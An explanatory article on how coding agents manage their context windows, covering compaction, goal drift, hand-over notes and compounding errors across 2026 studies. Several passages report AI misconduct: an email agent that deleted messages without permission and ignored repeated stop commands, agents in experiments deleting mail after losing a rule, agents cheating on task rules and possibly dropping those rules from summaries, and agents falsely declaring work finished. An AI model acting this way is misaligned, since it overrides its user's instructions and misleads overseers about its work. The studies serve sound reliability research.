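Caching also makes it expensive to delete old text from a conversation. Suppose a useless 20,000-token test log sits near the start of a 400,000-token conversation. Deleting it saves $0.004 per turn, but the request no longer matches the cache from that point on, so the next call costs about $3 more. Recovering that cost would take roughly 740 turns, and the conversation would outgrow the window first. Removing the log can still be worthwhile for accuracy, because cached tokens take up space in the window and compete for attention just as uncached ones do.

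### What fills an agent's window

Suppose the shop's developer asked for the price filter, and the agent has been working on it for about a hundred turns. The figures below are invented but plausible for a session of that length.

| Contents | Tokens | Still useful |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| The developer's request and the specification | 1,000 | 1,000 |
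| Twelve source files, four of them read again after edits | 64,000 | 48,000 |
| Output of 15 runs of the test suite | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| Two abandoned attempts | 40,000 | 500 |
| Total | 220,000 | 80,500 |

Nearly two thirds of this window is out of date, and the developer's request and specification make up less than half a percent of it. Only the latest test run describes the current code. The only valuable information in the abandoned attempts is why each one failed, which fits into a few sentences.

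An agent working from such a window may retry the first abandoned approach because the explanation of its failure is buried in a long error log. It may edit `listing.py` from an old copy and undo its own earlier change, or open the file again although the current version is already in the conversation. It may also rename a parameter of `page_count` against the developer's instruction. OpenAI says in its announcement that earlier models sometimes took a message sent partway through a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. It says GPT-6 Astra does this less.

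None of these behaviours proves that a full context window is the cause. For example, an agent that has run out of ideas repeats itself even in a short conversation.

### How common context defects are

He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, looked for such problems in the records of agents' runs. They took 200 cases from three coding benchmarks and had two experienced reviewers label each record for 11 kinds of defect, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. They then built programs that detect the same defects automatically. Three of the defects concern the context window:

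| Defect | Meaning | Share of cases flagged |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Ghost context | Outdated, redundant or already summarised text stays in the window for a long time, and the agent hardly uses it | 61% |
| Oversized rules | Standing instructions take up a large part of the window at every step | 43% |
| Context window thrashing | The agent loads a lot of material, soon fills the window and compresses it before it can make proper use of it | 47% |

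The old test logs in the price-filter session are ghost context, which is text that stays in the window after it has stopped serving a purpose. Old text that still has a purpose, such as a rule the agent must follow or a summary it deliberately kept, does not count. A project with 60,000 tokens of style rules and tool descriptions would probably have oversized rules, even if each rule is sensible. A sign of thrashing is that the agent has to rediscover things. For example, it works out that products with equal prices change places between pages, loses this when its context is compressed, and has to work it out again.

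The percentages are approximate because between 78% and 84% of the detectors' alarms for these three defects were correct, and the detectors missed some real cases. The models were also older than today's best. The newest ones included from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

He and colleagues found related defects in how the agents used their tools. In 38% of cases, the detectors flagged near-identical steps that the agent repeated although nothing had changed. Rerunning tests after an edit did not count as a repeat. In 42% of cases, the detectors flagged steps whose results did not affect anything the agent did later.

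Runs with context defects failed more often. Failure was linked more strongly with thrashing than with ghost context, and most strongly with steps that had no effect and with runs that kept getting longer without consolidating their progress. These are correlations, and as with the link between long sessions and failure, a hard task can cause both the defect and the failure. Ghost context was so common that many agents must have succeeded in spite of it.

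Context management scores also varied somewhat with the harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 Coder Plus scored 0.70 in Claude Code and 0.65 in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 in Codex and 0.71 in OpenCode.

### Keeping clutter out

Since deleting old text breaks the cache, it is cheaper to keep the text out of the conversation in the first place. Test output is an easy place to start. In a project that uses the test program pytest, the agent can run:

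```
pytest -q --tb=short > test.log 2>&1
status=$?
tail -n 20 test.log
(exit $status)
```

This saves the full output in a file and puts only the last 20 lines, which normally include the list of failed tests, into the conversation. The agent can search the file if it needs more detail. At 500 tokens per run instead of 6,000, the 15 runs in the example would take up 7,500 tokens instead of 90,000. The second and fourth lines preserve pytest's result. Without them, the harness would receive the result of `tail`, which reports success even when tests have failed.

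The same approach works for source files if the agent searches for a function and reads only the lines around it. A harness can also load the description of a rarely used tool only when the agent needs it. Sub-agents save more space, because a search through hundreds of files then fills a sub-agent's window instead of the main agent's. Instructions that must hold for the whole session belong in a file or, better, in a test. If a test calls `page_count` with its current parameter names, renaming one makes the test fail, and the error appears at the end of the conversation, where the model is very unlikely to miss it.

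Zhang and colleagues measured something similar by adding a second agent that wrote new tests, ran the original library to get the correct answers, and sent any errors back to the coding agent. With DeepSeek V3.1 under OpenHands-bash, two rounds raised the share of solved tasks from 26% to 43%. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts and the new information in the tests, so the result does not show how much the reminders alone helped.

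### When more context helps

An agent can also do worse when it has too little context. In a blog post on GPT-6 Astra, the programmer Simon Willison compares the model's results under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 under the benchmark's default harness. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 under OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The improvement can't be credited to either change alone, but reusing earlier work evidently raised the score and lowered the cost.

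Google makes a similar case for longer output. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon can produce up to a million tokens in one run, up from 64,000. Google says this lets the model keep earlier information and decisions together instead of splitting the work into separate sessions. This is plausible, but Kumari gives no measurement of how much the longer limit helps.

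Keeping earlier context should help more when the parts of a task are closely connected. Converting unrelated files needs little shared context. In a long debugging session, the output from the third failure may explain the tenth, and an agent that no longer has that output may spend hours finding it again.

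## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised or restarted

When the context window fills before the job is done, the harness has to shorten the conversation or start a new one. There are four common ways to do this, and many harnesses combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What survives | Who decides |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Compaction | The conversation, sometimes without the latest turns | A summary | The model that writes the summary |
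| Dropping old tool output | Results of old commands and file reads | The agent's own messages and a record of each tool call | A fixed rule in the harness |
| Fresh start with hand-over notes | The prompt, the notes and the project's files | Whatever earlier agents saved in those files | The agents that wrote the notes |
| Retrieval from stored history | A complete log kept outside the context window | Everything, though the agent sees only what it looks up | The agent, each time it searches |

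*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in Codex. When the conversation passes a token threshold, the harness sends all of it to the model with a request for a summary, which then replaces the conversation. Under the default prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing*, the summary should cover the task and its constraints, the state of the work, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. In Anthropic's example, about 100,000 tokens shrink to 2,000–3,000. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that keeps the last few turns word for word.

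Dropping old tool output shortens the history without a summary. By default, Anthropic's version starts when the context reaches 100,000 tokens and replaces all but the three most recent tool results with a placeholder. The agent can usually read a file again, so it loses little permanently. The exception is output it cannot reproduce, such as the log of a test that fails once in fifty runs. If the agent has a tool for saving notes, it gets a warning before the results are removed and can copy what it needs into a file.

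Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes an agent that only prepares the project for fresh starts. In one test, this agent expanded a request to copy Anthropic's chat website into more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also wrote a start-up script and a progress file. Each later session was meant to make some progress, leave the code in working order and update the notes.

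In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness records every event in a permanent log and the agent can retrieve any part of it, so no history is discarded. But an agent that no longer knows a rule exists has no reason to search the log for it.

### Goal drift

Anthropic calls the gradual loss of the original objective over many turns "goal drift". Compaction makes it worse because every summary leaves something out, and edge cases and prohibitions are easily lost. Suppose that the shop's agent fills its window while building the price filter and produces this summary:

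```
Task: let customers filter products by price (specs/filter.md).
Done: filter form and database query. 9 of 11 filter tests pass.
Next: page_count must count only the filtered products.
      Add a parameter for the price range.
```

The summary describes the work well, but it leaves out the developer's instruction to keep the parameters of `page_count` unchanged because another program calls it. The next step breaks that instruction. Neither the specification nor the code mentions the other program, so the agent cannot rediscover the instruction by reading files.

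Later summaries cannot restore the rule either, because each one builds on the one before. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that summarising the full history afresh each time would cost too much. In their example, summarising an 800,000-token session in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take about 26 minutes.

If a constraint survives each compaction with probability *p*, and the compactions are independent, it survives *n* of them with probability

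pⁿ

If each compaction independently has a 95% chance of keeping a rule, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions. If the developer gave ten such rules, about six would remain on average, and the chance of keeping all ten would be 0.6%. Real compactions are not independent, since a model that keeps a rule once will probably keep it again. Repeating a rule also gives it another chance to survive.

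Some loss is unavoidable because the model must write the summary before anyone knows which details later steps will need. In a test of this, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a conversation and told Anthropic's compaction service that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was among them. The answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such checks, made far fewer errors at the same size. An agent that has to remember which of thousands of files it has converted should therefore keep the list on disk.

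### An agent that deleted email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. According to her account, which Willison quotes, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails.

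Yue sent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted her whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails.

The compaction explanation rests on Yue's own diagnosis. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but may have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three messages that arrived after it had started deleting.

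*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on the case. The researchers gave an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox and a similar instruction, let the conversation grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it and told the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions.

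The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

### How many rules summaries lose

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules on matters such as how to work and what to keep private. They inserted the rules into long conversations, compacted the conversations and used a model to judge whether each rule was still there. On average, 17% survived. Rules about how to carry out a task survived least often. Rules were more likely to survive when the conversation was shorter or the rule came near the end. Emphasising or repeating a rule helped somewhat.

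This test is harsher than ordinary use because the researchers placed the rules in conversations that mostly had nothing to do with them, and most of the models that wrote the summaries were small and open. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation. Even when the constraints came from real GitHub issues and applied to the work in progress, no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 tested.

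Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models. Their agents had to rebuild two command-line programs without copying the originals, using the internet, or basing the new code on the old programs. The harness sent these three rules once, in its first message. Although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the summaries gradually lost them:

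| Compaction | Average number of the three rules missing |
| :- | -: |
| First | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.93 |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 |

The first summary thus kept 69% of the rules and the tenth 36%. That decline is equivalent to a survival rate of about 0.93 per compaction, close to the 0.95 in the example above. The comparison is rough because the later figures come only from runs that compacted many times. Losses also varied greatly by model. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

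Some agents cheated on the task, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have made them start. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led the agents to leave the rules out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, containing 269 constraints. The first summary after each constraint kept it 81% of the time, a much higher rate than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Much of that difference is probably because over a third of the constraints described features to build, and the summaries lost only 6% of those. The summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

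An instruction such as "Don't touch the payment code" is harder to recover after a summary or restart than a description of a feature. The unfinished code and its tests also describe the feature, but a prohibition leaves no trace in the project if the agent obeys it.

### Why test scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues found that repeated compaction barely affected the performance of the newer models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model's scores stayed about the same as the compaction threshold varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks: rebuilding programs, reproducing machine-learning papers and training small models. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at thresholds of 260,000 or more, but 0.38 at 160,000, where it had to compact most often.

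None of the alternatives tested did better than an ordinary summary written by the same model. Adding a file with the full history didn't help, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it, scoring 0.24. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrote adequate summaries for Opus 4.6, but with Haiku's summaries GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers dropped by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's dropped by 0.20, to 0.18. The experiments covered only a few tasks, with two runs per setting, so they could easily have missed small effects.

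These benchmarks suit compaction well because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is on disk, so the agent can recover most of what the summary leaves out. Test scores also don't usually depend on whether the agent followed instructions about how to work. A team that judges its harness only by whether it finishes tasks would miss most of the losses that Salle and colleagues found.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

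One remedy is to store rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy any lasting rules into a list, which the harness added to every compacted conversation. The list captured 90–95% of the rules. In a test that required choosing between an action that obeyed a rule and one that broke it, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

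Some systems try to limit what is lost when an agent's history is summarised. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. *AutoCompact* (2026) keeps the original task unchanged and trains the model to choose when to compact its history, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts the repair. Gemini CLI has the model check afterwards whether the summary lost anything critical, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

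Rules in the project's standing instructions also survive, because the harness sends those instructions with every request. For actions such as deleting email, withholding permission until it is needed is safer than relying on a rule, because an agent can break a rule that is still in its context.

### How hand-over notes fail

Starting a new agent avoids repeated summaries, but that agent depends on what earlier ones wrote down. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests, agents often tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next agent found half-finished code with no explanation and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, an agent sometimes saw that many features existed and declared the whole job done.

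Notes can also preserve false claims, which Yang, He and colleagues found are common in agents' reports. If such a report goes into the progress file, the next agent reads it as history and has no memory of the work to check it against. Faults already in the code also survive a fresh start. In the BOBA-BENCH benchmark, a restart alone repaired none of them.

Even a plan written in good faith can go out of date. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic engineers, Wilson says that the long feature lists in the earlier harness could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. For this reason, Anthropic's later planning agent describes the product and leaves out most technical details.

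The format of the notes matters as well. Anthropic's team chose JSON, a structured data format, for the feature list because models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. For the price filter, an entry might look like this:

```
{
  "feature": "filter by price",
  "check": "pytest tests/acceptance/filter",
  "passes": false,
  "commit": "a41f9c2",
  "tried": "filtering after paging: some pages come out half empty"
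}
```

The next agent can run the check instead of trusting the entry. The commit identifies the version of the code the entry describes, so the agent can see what has changed since. The last line keeps the agent from repeating a failed approach.

Finally, notes get longer over time. If every session added 1,500 tokens to a progress file, the file would reach 300,000 tokens after 200 sessions. Every new agent that read all of it would be reading mostly about work finished long ago.

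Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, measured how much agents benefit from notes when answering questions about databases. They had GPT-5.6 Sol explore the databases, study 12 sample queries and write notes for later runs. A 2.5-kilobyte file, perhaps 600 tokens, raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. A 162-kilobyte file describing the databases' structure saved the agents some exploration but slightly lowered their accuracy. The two files had different purposes, so the difference in size may not explain the result. The researchers suspect that the agents relied too heavily on the larger file.

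Such files need pruning. Anthropic offers a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and tidies the stored notes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), users can let it change the notes automatically or approve each change first. Approval seems worth the effort for notes that contain prohibitions, because tidying is a kind of summarising and could lose the prohibitions in the same way.

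### Reset or summarise

Huntley and Dex favour clearing the conversation every round, and Anthropic at first took a similar view. In its November 2025 post, it said compaction wasn't enough, and that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with only a broad request, failed to build a web application good enough for real use.

One reason for resets was that some models start to wrap up their work too early as they approach what they treat as the limit of their context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". In a later post on building whole applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone could not fix the problem. A reset fixed it because the new agent began with an almost empty window.

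Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic removed the resets from its harness, calling them "dead weight" for that model in *Scaling Managed Agents*. However, Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 still had the habit and Opus 4.6 did not. In both accounts, one continuous session with compaction worked in Anthropic's experiments by Opus 4.6.

The first post may still have been right about Opus 4.5, because the later harness also had one agent to plan the product and another to test it. The coding agent therefore no longer worked from a broad request alone.

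Newer models have made other parts of the harness unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped making the agent build one feature at a time, and Prabaker reports that the agent worked coherently for two hours without this structure. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic kept the planner, the separate tester and the shared files on disk.

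The results from Salle and colleagues also favour compaction, at least for finishing tasks. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even after 16 or more compactions, but GPT-5.3-Codex got worse from about the eighth. Salle and colleagues did not test a fresh start with hand-over notes, so their results cannot show which approach is better. In *AutoCompact*, a model trained to work with compaction solved fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its requests to compact. This is some evidence that compaction can help, but the model may simply have had less training without it.

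The strongest evidence for a reset is that it preserves the rules in the prompt file. Ralph sends the same file in every round, so a prohibition in it reaches the hundredth agent word for word, whereas in a compacted session it may have passed through a hundred summaries. That advantage disappears if the harness puts the original request back after each compaction. A reset also deletes any instructions that a developer types during a session, unless someone saves them.

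Prabaker and Wilson would choose between compaction and resets by testing them on the actual work, and Prabaker still sees a use for resets. Resets suit a list of separate features, because each agent needs only the prompt, the code and a short note. Compaction is probably better for a long debugging session, where most of what the agent has learned comes from failed attempts.

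## How an undetected mistake affects the tasks that follow

Each new task builds on the code from earlier tasks, whether the loop keeps one conversation or starts a new one each round. Suppose the shop's `page_count` still returns 2 pages for 21 products, and no test covers this case. The next task is to add a printable catalogue. The agent calls `page_count`, prints two pages, writes a test that compares the number of printed pages with `page_count`, and reports success. The catalogue is missing a product, and the developer now has two features to repair.

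Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, call this kind of error a silent miss, meaning that the agent submits wrong work as complete and gets no sign that it is wrong. To judge how much silent misses harm later work, it helps to know first how often a long run would fail if they did no such harm.

### The compounding formula

If each task succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent completes *n* in a row with probability pⁿ, the same formula as for a rule surviving repeated compaction. At 95% per task, the chance of completing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance drops below one half at the 14th task. To complete 20 in a row 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per task.

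According to *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the formula assumes that every task has the same chance of success, that failures are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real runs can do better or worse than it predicts. If an agent succeeds at every task in half of its projects and at 90% of tasks in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-task runs instead of the 36% the formula predicts. Repairing mistakes later also raises the completion rate, while mistakes that make later tasks harder lower it.

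Peng and colleagues therefore use the formula as a baseline. In their example, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four 41% of the time. If it makes all four only 10% of the time, the extra failures need an explanation, such as damage from earlier edits or a cluttered conversation.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs using simulated web services and found much better results than the formula predicts. The models completed 93% of single steps and 74% of 20-step chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Success on the chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-step rates.

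Part of that gap comes from the grading. An agent had to deliver a correctly formatted answer after every step when the steps were tested separately, but only once per chain. In 77% of the failed chains, this delivery was the only thing that went wrong. The chains also required less work than their length suggests, since successful runs made a median of 14 calls. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the assumption that errors compound independently a useful null model rather than a confirmed law.

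### Twenty requests without feedback

Cuadron and Gupta tested the formula on programming. Their benchmark, BOBA-BENCH, consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for places where developers had changed code and tests together, then used a model to write a specification from the new tests. Models from three families then checked each specification against the tests. The developers' own code had to pass every test at every step.

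The agent receives the specification for the first request, edits the project and submits its work. After each submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result. The agent starts each of the remaining nineteen requests in a new conversation, with the code as it left it, and does not know that the requests form a chain. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

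A request counts as a miss if its own hidden tests fail, and as a regression if the agent's work on it breaks another test. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test, even if the agent had to repair earlier mistakes. The agents completed an average of 51% of chains, and 39% without any miss or regression.

| Model | Requests completed within chains (%) | Chains complete at the end (%) | Chains with no miss or regression (%) |
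| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 38.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 38.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 45.2 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 27.5 |

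The same agents completed 95% of requests on average when they started each one from the developers' correct code, compared with 66–84% within chains. The rate within chains is lower mainly because a request there counts as completed only if no test from an earlier request is still failing, so one unrepaired mistake counts against every request after it. The agents made a new mistake in 8.6% of requests. In another 18%, they did the new work correctly and broke nothing, but left an old failure in place. The sample behind the 95% was probably also easier, because it covers only points in a project that the agent could reach with all earlier requests correct.

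The formula fits the last column of the table well. Among chains with no failure so far, the chance of a first failure was about 3–6% per request, depending on the model, and it did not fall as the chain went on. Compounding Opus 5.5's average rate over 20 requests predicts that 56.8% of chains stay free of failures, and 55.7% did on the first attempt. For Opus 4.8, the prediction is 28.7% and the actual share was 27.5%. Cuadron and Gupta estimated the rates from these same chains, so the close match shows that the rate was roughly constant but does not show that failures were independent.

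Failures were clearly correlated across models. In 44 of the chains, every model failed on the first attempt, whereas fewer than one such chain would be expected if failures were independent. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A second model used as a backup is therefore likely to fail at many of the same requests as the first.

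### Bad code or undetected mistakes

An agent's later requests could fail because its code is hard to extend or because the code contains undetected mistakes. To separate the two causes, Cuadron and Gupta first gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by its developers and one by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. The success rate on the agent's code was 1 percentage point lower on average, and at most 3.6 points lower for any of the eleven models. Agent code that passes the tests is therefore nearly as good a base as human code, at least over the 4 to 14 earlier requests tested.

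They then let agents continue after a silent miss and graded the next request only on its own tests, so that the old failure did not count twice. Across five models, the failure rate was 18 points higher on average than after a verified success. But the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so for three models they also tried the same requests from the developers' correct code:

| How often the next request failed | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
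| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| After a verified success | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The requests in the row above, from the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The undetected mistake raised the failure rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, which roughly doubled it for GPT-6 Astra and more than quadrupled it for Kimi K3. Fable 5's increase was the smallest and could be due to chance.

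Peng and colleagues describe a similar result from another benchmark, ChainSWE, where agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Those earlier changes included both correct and incorrect work, so the comparison cannot show which caused the drop.

Agents in BOBA-BENCH rarely found their old mistakes. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests.

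### Why agents miss their own mistakes

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this did little to prevent misses. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, as in the catalogue example.

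Cuadron and Gupta identify this reliance on the agent's own tests as one of four causes of failure. The most common of the other three is breaking something unrelated to the request, which accounted for 28% of all failed requests and 44% of the first failures in a chain. Agents left out part of the specification in 14% of failures. In another 18%, they wrote the wrong logic or never connected the new code to the rest of the program.

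These shares are rough because a model assigned the labels. In an earlier check, two models chose the same label only 55% of the time. A second model reran the doubtful cases and attributed about a sixth of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

Most of the regressions that began a chain's failures broke something the same model had built, typically three requests earlier. For example, in request 8 of a chain on Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators, which are markers placed above a function to register it as a command. Each worked on its own. Request 9 was to make all three work together on one function. In the new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them.

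All 41 application tests in the repository passed, as did the hidden test for request 9. But two of the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

The agent couldn't see those two tests because BOBA-BENCH never adds the tests for finished requests to the project, although a team normally would. In a separate run that did add them, success on the next request rose by 4–5 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 93–95%, which removed most of the remaining failures. Some of the gain came from names and conventions in the tests that later requests also relied on. Even so, committing an acceptance test with each finished request looks like one of the easiest protections to add.

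### The effect of being told that something is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a simple check would help. Whenever the hidden tests for the chain's requests failed, a new agent received the latest specification and a message that external verification had failed. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models the gain could be due to chance. The share of chains with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the repairing agent had no memory of the original work and sometimes broke something else.

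A successful repair seems to remove most of the harm to later work. In a version of the experiment that ran each chain of requests in a single conversation, Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7% of the time after a repaired mistake and 22.7% of the time after an unrepaired one. Part of this difference may arise because the mistakes it repaired were less serious.

Telling Opus 5.5 which tests had failed worked much better than repeatedly telling it that something had failed. It repaired 16.8% of its misses after one message saying only that something had failed, and 28.8% after up to four. When the message named the failing tests, it repaired 44.5% in a single round, though it also broke other tests more often.

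An imperfect check can still help. In the single-conversation experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from checking. These false alarms did more harm when each repair began in a fresh conversation. At the one-in-ten rate, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs broke something, depending on the model.

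Running the hidden tests took about 17 seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent per check. Writing them costs more, but BOBA-BENCH gets them free from the projects' developers.

### How far the results apply

BOBA-BENCH differs from ordinary work in ways that could make agents look worse or better. Its agents get no hand-over notes and no tests from finished requests, both of which a well-run loop would provide. But the projects are small, with a median of about 420 lines of Python at the start of the first chain, so an agent can read everything its change might affect.

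The benchmark covers only Python, and no human has yet reviewed the specifications. Two models failed to solve a fifth of the specifications in up to 16 combined attempts, even when they started from the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta kept these specifications because the developers' code passes the tests and model reviewers judged the text sufficient. Although a chain has 20 requests, the longest sequence of dependent requests in a typical chain is only about six, counting one request as dependent on another if it uses functions, classes or modules that the other introduced.

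Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled changes from these projects almost word for word, but they did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised. In a test on 58 chains, four models completed no more chains with the Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi harnesses than with the minimal harness used in the main experiment.

The tests measure only whether code works. Another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, comes closer to measuring whether people can read it. For these reasons, the 51% is a poor prediction for any particular project. The comparison between verified and unverified code is more reliable, because it holds the model, the requests and the tests constant.

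### Can one model check another?

Without hidden tests, a second agent can review each change instead. Anthropic recommends giving every agent's output to a separate agent that tries to find fault with it, partly to counter what it calls "self-preferential bias", Claude's tendency to prefer its own results when asked to judge them. It recommends the same pattern for large migrations such as Bun's move from Zig to Rust. Anthropic gives no measurements of the bias or of how well the remedy works.

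Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without being told which model had written each one. Every wrong implementation was matched with a correct one by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could read the code and write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were too lenient, accepting 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models were too strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

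Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and 50 are wrong. At the measured rates, Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would stop about 12 wrong changes and 74 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would stop 30 wrong changes and about 555 correct ones. Frequent false alarms did a lot of harm in the earlier experiment, so a reviewer as strict as GPT-6 Astra could cancel out most of its own benefit.

The reviews also support Anthropic's claim of bias. The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Every review took place in a fresh container with no author named, so a separate context window alone evidently does not remove the bias. A plausible reason is that a model tends to misread a specification the same way twice. Using a different model as the reviewer reduces the leniency, but that reviewer is still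 not good at telling correct implementations from wrong ones.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers did better in other 2026 experiments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a large framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. The reviewers had the original bug report, the repository and tools to run tests.

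At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong patches and only 6% of the correct ones, and each review cost about $0.12. At low effort, it rejected 33% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews and no verdict changed, so asking the same reviewer again would probably add little.

The same model did much worse in BOBA-BENCH, where it rejected 23% of the wrong code. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. For instance, bug reports often include an example of the faulty behaviour that a reviewer can try, and Django has a large test suite. It is also uncertain how well the reviewers in the Django study did. A model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks, so some of the patches counted as wrongly accepted may have been acceptable.

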